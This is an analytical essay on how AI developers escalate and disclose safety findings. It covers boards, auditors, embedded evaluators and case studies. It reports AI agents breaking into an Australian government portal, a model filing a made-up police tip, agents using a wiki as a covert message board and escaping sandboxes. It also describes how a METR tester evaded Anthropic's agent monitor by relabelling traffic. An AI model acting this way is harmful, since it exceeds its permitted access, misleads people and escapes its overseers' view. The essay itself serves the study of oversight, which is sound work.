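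The Trust is better placed to act on information than to find it. Anthropic has not said that the trustees employ anyone to investigate for them, and outsiders who visit for briefings will mostly hear what the presenters have prepared. The chief executive and his sister, the president, are both directors, so other directors may find it awkward to ask whether he is withholding information. Companies listed on the New York Stock Exchange must have their outside directors meet regularly without management. Anthropic's directors and trustees could do the same and invite the security chief to one meeting each quarter.

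### Internal auditors who report to the board

Delaware law entitles directors to inspect company records for any purpose reasonably related to their position, so a chief executive cannot lawfully refuse such a request. But directors have to know which records to ask for, and internal auditors would work full time to find that out.

Schuett cites studies that link internal audit with stronger controls, better financial results and better fraud prevention. The fraud results are the most relevant here, because a fraudster also tries to keep something from the board. But they are mostly correlations, and a company that takes auditing seriously may have been more honest to begin with.

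He also warns that auditing adds friction, that senior managers can capture the auditors, and that the benefits depend on auditors being able to recognise bad practices. The imagined chief executive could capture the auditors by cutting the team's budget or hinting to its head that a promotion was coming. The usual defence is for the board's audit committee to appoint the head of audit, set the salary and approve any dismissal.

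Lack of expertise may be harder to fix. An auditor trained in accounting could confirm that every hacking test had a signed safety form without checking whether the monitors were on. The audit team would need people who can read an agent's transcripts, and the company's research teams want to hire the same people.

Auditors are also slow. If a team can examine four of a company's twelve main safety processes each year, it reaches each one only every three years, and an AI company may change its testing systems several times in that period. Frequent checks on the most dangerous activities would help, and the auditors should choose what to check without asking the chief executive.

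The New York Stock Exchange requires listed companies to have an internal audit team that assesses risk management. Not For Private Gain cites reports that OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner. Listing on the exchange would require OpenAI to have such a team after a transition period, though auditors hired for a share sale would probably focus on the accounts.

### Outside evaluators inside the company

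Embedded evaluators work for another organisation but have access to a developer's systems, documents and staff similar to an employee's. Other industries have long used resident inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two at each nuclear plant, and bank supervisors maintain a constant presence at the largest American banks, as Charnock and colleagues point out. Those inspectors have legal powers, whereas AI evaluators have access only with the developer's permission.

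The first such assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems took place in March 2026, when one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents. The employee found that the monitor covered only traffic labelled as coming from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and that changing one setting relabelled the traffic so that the monitor missed it. Another fault had left some agents' work unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. METR did not describe any formal procedure for escalating the matter if Anthropic had refused to act.

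METR and Redwood had less freedom when they investigated the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI. They could not query the model involved or inspect the infrastructure data directly. OpenAI could remove any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR said OpenAI also redacted some findings from their October test of its monitoring, according to Hindustan Times.

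Anthropic's terms have become more generous. In October it gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to those of its own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited categories of material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture. UA.News, citing TechCrunch, reports that METR may say publicly what kind of material Anthropic removed and whether it agrees. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access, such as the biosafety organisation SecureBio, still need the company's permission to publish.

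Redaction limits affect what the public can read, and also what a board can read if it has no copy of the full report. If the evaluators discover the two escapes, a chief executive with OpenAI's broad redaction rights could cut the passage about them, and directors who read only the published version would miss it. Anthropic's October terms would make this much harder. He might try having lawyers run the investigation into the escapes so he could claim the results were privileged, but METR could still disclose that he had removed something.

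A good statement about redactions tells directors when to ask for the full text. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR stated that it had disclosed every redaction important to its conclusions. Charnock and colleagues note that the companies still had some supporting context removed without a mark at each place. METR does not always judge whether a company was right to withhold information. METR (2025) found Anthropic's redactions to a 2025 report justified on balance, but in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR said it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave out non-public evidence on which the report relied.

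Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators take serious findings to a senior employee responsible for safety, and take the most serious or unresolved ones to an independent body such as OpenAI's committee or Anthropic's Trust. In exceptional cases, evaluators would go to a government. They don't specify what should trigger each step, so a chief executive could delay escalation by continuing to describe the escapes as a problem his staff were about to resolve.

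A simpler rule would have evaluators send their full report to the directors and management on the same day. The chief executive could then dispute the findings but not keep them from the board. Since the evaluators work at the company's invitation, he might still end the arrangement unless the board reserved that decision for itself.

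## Whether findings stall before anyone decides about disclosure

When an AI company says nothing about a serious problem, outsiders often assume that its executives knew and hid it. But a finding can sit in a log, a team's chat or a manager's inbox, in which case nobody has decided to hide anything. The argument for this explanation has three steps:

1. A company tells outsiders about a finding only when someone with the authority to do so knows about it and decides to tell them.
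2. Many serious findings never reach such a person, or reach them late.
3. So much of the silence is failed escalation and not concealment.

Concealment means that someone with the authority to decide about disclosure knew about a finding and chose to keep quiet so that outsiders wouldn't learn of it. An executive who waits a week to check the facts is delaying disclosure, which may be wrong but isn't concealment.

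Disclosure takes a decision, almost by definition. Outsiders sometimes learn of an incident without one, as Hugging Face did when it detected the intrusion itself, but then the company has disclosed nothing. Even when a law requires disclosure, someone must know that there is something to report.

It is less clear who has the authority to disclose a finding. Many companies let security staff report flaws in other people's software without asking an executive, so outsiders may hear of a finding that never reached leadership. In July 2026, for instance, OpenAI reported the flaw in Artifactory to its developer within days. Telling a government that the company's own agent has broken into the government's computers is a much bigger admission, but OpenAI's staff handled one such case as if it were an ordinary software flaw.

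### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an experimental model to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. OpenAI never planned to release the model, which ran without the company's usual safeguards. The company expected it to use published statistics. When the model had trouble finding them, it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website that Services Australia runs for the national health insurance scheme. It ran commands, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own, according to the company statement in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model reached anyone's medical records.

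In November an Australian minister tabled in parliament almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. The dates below are Australian and come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), except the last two, which come from WBOI's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
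| June 19 | The agent enters the portal |
| By August 12 | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| September 11 | The agency's cybersecurity staff see the email |
| September 15 | They confirm that the flaw exists |
| About September 19 | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials hear of it |
| September 22 | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing |
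| September 24 | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese speaks to Sam Altman and tells the public |

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have noticed the breach for up to 54 days. According to Reuters' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian Senate inquiry on AI* (2026), the company says it learned of the breach only in August, while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. Before then, nobody had failed to escalate a finding, because no employee had one yet, and so nobody could have decided to tell Australia.

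Services Australia remained unaware of the flaw for at least another 29 days while people at OpenAI knew about it. The flaw stayed open during that time, and anyone else who found it could have used it.

Jason Kwon, the lawyer whose advice was in dispute in 2023, is now OpenAI's chief strategy officer. On October 6 he apologised to a parliamentary committee in Sydney and gave two reasons for OpenAI's conduct. Information Age reported that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before it spoke to those affected, which would explain the delay. The Kenyan broadcaster KBC quotes him as saying that people had seen the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact "the technical counterparties". That would explain whom OpenAI contacted.

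Gathering facts is a weak excuse for a month's delay. OpenAI wrote in its email that it had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, but in a later statement it listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. A month of private checking had therefore not produced an accurate account. Services Australia presumably had its own server records and could have helped if OpenAI had asked sooner.

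It is more plausible that staff saw a technical problem. OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian government sites, and not all of it was serious. On one, the model had apparently only downloaded public statistics after failing to get past the access controls. On another, the site's own public tool had supplied the credentials. Someone working through this list could easily have read it as a set of badly protected websites. The security team reported a "security vulnerability" to an address that Services Australia provides for tip-offs from the public. The message offered a briefing and signed off with "Best", and TechRadar's *OpenAI's AI accessed government files, and its disclosure email was weirdly cheerful* describes its tone as strange. General Motors' engineers made a similar mistake when they classed stalling cars as an annoyance. In both companies, the label staff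 chose affected who heard about the problem.

The email is also evidence against concealment. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that Australia might never have discovered the breach without it, and a company determined to hide an attack would be unlikely to report it to the victim. It seems more likely that a security team was following its ordinary procedure, though someone who wanted to be able to say that OpenAI had reported the breach, while attracting as little attention as possible, might have written much the same email.

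It isn't clear when Altman learned of the breach. He knew by September 24, when Albanese described their phone call to reporters, but he may have known for weeks or heard shortly before they spoke. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, reports that Altman declined to appear at the October hearing, so the committee could not ask him. Showing that he was uninformed until the government raised the matter would require a dated message or a witness who briefed him. Kwon referred to what "people" thought without identifying anyone. The 29 days were mainly a slow decision about disclosure if an executive knew in August, but mainly a failure of escalation if only the security team knew.

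Services Australia was slow to escalate too. Its staff took almost 36 hours to see the email, checked it after the weekend, and confirmed the flaw the next day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity officials heard roughly nine days after the email. Some officials then worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. The agency's staff were apparently checking whether the message was true, which resembles Kwon's explanation. They had less information than OpenAI, which already had the agent's records.

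Kwon told the committee that OpenAI would now notify affected organisations even before it fully understood what had happened. The company told the New South Wales government about another incident within 48 hours, he said. Its new monitoring had helped, because a company can report an incident promptly only if it has detected it.

### Claude's false police tip

On October 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model it was testing had submitted a made-up tip about an unsolved murder through a police form. Philadelphia's police said it was "unacceptable" that Anthropic took two months to notice and report it. This account comes from a short summary accompanying Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's Jason Kwon Apologizes to Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), on a site that collects reports of AI misbehaviour, so it is weaker evidence than the Australian documents.

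The summary doesn't separate the time Anthropic took to notice the tip from the time it took to report it. The case resembles the first 54 days of the Medicare breach if staff noticed the tip in early October, or the next 29 days if they noticed it in August. Meanwhile, the tip could have led detectives to pursue an innocent person.

Three days before this disclosure, Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told the Australian committee that his company would have reported a breach like OpenAI's "within a matter of days or sooner", according to Pearlman. His statement could still be accurate if Anthropic took nearly two months to notice the tip and a few days to report it, since a company can keep a promise of prompt notice and still leave a victim uninformed for months.

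### Cases in which leaders knew

In early 2023 a hacker stole details from an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed the company's newest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told staff at a company-wide meeting in April 2023 and also told the board, but decided not to tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners.

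They did not tell the FBI either. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, they believed that the hacker had no ties to a foreign government and that the theft did not threaten national security. The public learned of the theft in July 2024 from two people familiar with the matter.

This finding passed through every step except disclosure outside the company. Executives told a large part of the company about it, and their reason for not telling customers was reasonable. Their decision not to call the FBI is harder to defend, because they were relying on their own judgement of who the hacker was, and the FBI was much better placed to check it.

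The Wall Street Journal reported another such decision in February 2026, after a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The year before, OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT about gun violence. Employees debated whether to alert Canadian police, and some urged leaders to do so, but leaders decided against it. OpenAI banned the account and later said the conversations had not met its standard for contacting police, which was a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others.

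Escalation had worked in this case, because the evidence reached people who could decide, though they may have decided wrongly. Many people write about violence without planning any, and a company that reported them all would send police to a great many harmless users. David Marx's rule about judging the choice and not its result applies here too, so the decision should be judged by whether the standard was sensible given what the conversations contained. Outsiders can't judge that without reading the conversations.

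The evidence is less clear about DSEWiki, the German site that OpenAI's agents used as a message board. Researchers at Nightingale found that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits from people or entities connected with OpenAI's web addresses. They inferred that employees had probably found out and stopped the agents, Fortune (2026) reported. They may be right, but the training run might have ended around then for another reason. OpenAI acknowledged the "wiki incident" only after Reuters had written about it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. Citizen Digital got no immediate answer when it asked what the company had known. If the researchers are right, someone knew in the summer, but outsiders can't tell whether that person told an executive.

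### Where each case stopped

The table sorts the main cases by the step at which they stopped or waited longest. The last three come from other industries.

| Case | Where it stopped | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack (OpenAI) | Recognition | Nobody connected it with OpenAI's agents for nine days |
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | Recognition, then reporting or decision | Unnoticed for up to 54 days, then known for at least 29 |
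| Breaches of three organisations (Anthropic) | Probably recognition | Tests dating back to April; disclosure in July |
| Contractors' chats without filters (Anthropic) | Recognition | Unnoticed for eleven months |
| False police tip (Anthropic) | Probably recognition | About two months to detect and report |
| Agents' message board (OpenAI) | Reporting | Other staff had seen it, but the leaders handling the July server failure did not know |
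| Doubts about safety reviews (OpenAI, 2023) | Reporting | Reached the independent directors through a secret memo |
| Weak monitoring (OpenAI) | Decision | Executives put the schedule first |
| Weak security (OpenAI) | Decision | Executives and the board heard, and changes came slowly |
| Sycophantic update (OpenAI) | Decision | Favourable measurements outweighed testers' unease |
| Harmful images (Microsoft) | Decision | The product stayed available |
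| Theft from the staff forum (OpenAI) | Telling outsiders | Executives and the board knew |
| Account of the Tumbler Ridge attacker (OpenAI) | Telling outsiders | Leaders decided not to alert police |
| DSEWiki (OpenAI) | Unclear | Employees may have known |
| Flawed training (Anthropic) | Did not stop | Leadership acted, and told the public months later |
| Astra's hacking ability (OpenAI) | Did not stop | Leadership acted, and told the public the next day |
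| GPT-6.1 Astra's deception (OpenAI) | Did not stop | Leadership cancelled the launch |
| Ignition switch (General Motors) | Reporting | Committees never brought it to top executives, according to Valukas |
| Foam strike (Columbia) | Reporting | Managers received the conclusion without the doubts |
| Listeria (Blue Bell) | Reporting | Minutes contained no sign that directors had heard |

Fourteen of the seventeen AI cases stalled, or may have stalled, at some point. In seven of them, the main delay came before anyone with enough authority knew. That supports the claim that many findings reach a decision about disclosure late or never. But in five of the seven, the company's staff had not yet recognised what the evidence meant. Only the message board and the doubts about safety reviews are fairly clear failures to pass information on.

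So most of the stalls at AI companies were not failures of escalation. A hotline or a direct line to the board would not have helped with the Medicare breach before August, because nobody had anything to report. At General Motors and NASA, by contrast, engineers had recognised at least part of the problem, but what they knew got lost among committees and managers. AI companies may come to resemble those cases as their monitors improve and staff have more findings to pass on.

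The warnings also differ from the incidents with outside victims. Executives overruled warnings about monitoring and security before anything had gone wrong, so there was no victim to notify. Most of the incidents stalled at the recognition stage. The clearest exception is the 2023 theft, in which OpenAI itself was the victim.

### Leaders who arrange not to know

Executives can make it likely that a finding stalls before it reaches them. American law has a test for the most blatant version of this, called wilful blindness. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), the Supreme Court held that a person is wilfully blind if they believe that a fact is very probably true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The law then treats them much as if they had known. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about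 the copying.

The executives who received the emails about monitoring don't seem to meet this test. They would have had to believe that agents were probably escaping, and to have left the tests unmonitored to avoid finding out. The published evidence suggests that they expected the sandbox to hold and were in a hurry. OpenAI's conduct since July also points away from deliberate ignorance. It is searching its records back to November 2025, and each breach it discovers gives it another organisation to notify. But it began searching only after a victim had traced an attack to its servers.

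Leaders can also remain ignorant without avoiding any particular fact. An executive who loses his temper at bad news, or asks for a one-page summary of everything, will hear less and may find that comfortable. In a company like General Motors, where staff were reluctant to put safety concerns in writing, leaders can be partly to blame for a finding that stalls before it reaches them, so the step at which it stopped doesn't settle who was responsible.

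But a company can have a good reason for not knowing about misuse. Bot Mutiny reports that Orr could not tell the Australian committee whether Anthropic's customers had used its models against government systems, because of the company's "zero data retention" policy. Customers with confidential records want such a policy, and it was not designed to keep executives from learning about hacking. But it does prevent Anthropic from investigating some misuse.

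One way to tell these cases apart is to see what leaders do when they could easily learn more. An executive who hears that a test is unmonitored could ask for a check of ten transcripts by Friday. If he refuses the check without giving a reason, it is much harder to believe he merely didn't know.

### What a company knows in law

A company may legally count as knowing something that its executives don't. Under American agency law, courts generally attribute to a company what its employees learn about matters within their jobs. On that basis, OpenAI knew of the Medicare breach by August 12 at the latest, whether or not anyone had told Altman.

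Some courts have gone further and added together what different employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. An appeals court approved a jury instruction that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew. Other courts have been more cautious. In a 2010 fraud case against the contractor SAIC, another appeals court refused to combine innocent pieces of knowledge from several employees to find that a company had knowingly made a false claim.

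If a court combined employees' knowledge in this way, it might find that OpenAI knew in early July that its agents were using a message board, misusing Artifactory and reaching the internet against the rules, even though no single person seems to have understood all three.

Under Australia's Criminal Code, prosecutors can prove a company's intention or knowledge by showing that its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. Albanese said the government would examine whether OpenAI could face criminal charges, according to WBOI. A prosecution might be difficult, since nobody at OpenAI seems to have known of the access when it happened, and the task the company had set was about public statistics. But a court considering the company's culture would have reason to ask about the warnings that executives had overruled.

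These rules concern who should bear the consequences, so a court can hold that OpenAI knew on August 12 even if no executive decided to keep quiet that day. That may be enough for an outsider who wants to punish the company, but preventing another delay also requires knowing where the message stopped.

California's SB 53 can still speed up escalation, depending on whose discovery of a critical safety incident starts the 15-day reporting period. The law doesn't specify whose. If an on-call engineer's discovery counts, the 15 days run while her message waits in a manager's inbox, so the company has good reason to move it quickly. If only an executive's counts, a slow manager gives the company extra time. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so it probably wasn't reportable under SB 53, but a more serious incident could wait just as long.

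### Which cases become public

The seventeen AI cases are not a fair sample of what happens inside AI companies. They became public because a victim noticed, a company announced them, an employee talked or a court demanded evidence, and each of these routes favours some kinds of case over others.

Publicly known cases may overstate how often findings stall, because it is less embarrassing for a company to admit that nobody noticed an old finding than that its leaders chose to keep it quiet. Suppose AI companies have 100 serious findings in a year, of which 60 stall before reaching anyone with authority and 40 reach leaders who decide not to disclose them. If the public learns of 30% of the stalled findings and 10% of the others, it hears about 18 that stalled and 4 that leaders kept quiet. Stalled findings then make up 82% of the cases the public knows about, but only 60% of all cases.

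The bias could also go the other way, with stalled findings underrepresented among the public cases. Nobody can leak a finding that nobody recognised, whereas a decision to keep quiet leaves witnesses, some of them angry. Both the 2023 theft and the Tumbler Ridge debate became public through the press. If the public hears of 5% of 60 stalled findings and 20% of 40 others, it sees 3 and 8, and stalled findings seem to make up only 27% of the total. Companies that behaved identically would look careless under one bias and dishonest under the other.

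The table therefore can't show what share of silence comes from stalled findings. It does show that findings have stalled in at least two companies and that stalls can last for months. It also doesn't support the view that silence is always leadership's decision.

A better test would begin with a complete set of incidents, and OpenAI may soon have something close to one. By late September its search had already found 53 cases in which agents had posted images that people had uploaded, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Confirms Its AI Models Accessed US Government Websites* (2026). For each incident, the company could publish the dates when the agent acted, when an employee first recognised the problem, when an executive heard about it, and when OpenAI told the affected organisation. The gaps between these dates would show how long the company took to notice the problem, escalate it, and disclose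 it.

Even this set would leave out any cases the search missed, and the dates would come from OpenAI itself. An outside assessor with access to the alerts and messages could check a sample. The company said in September that it was introducing a framework for tracking and disclosing misbehaviour by its models, and it could record these dates there with little extra work.
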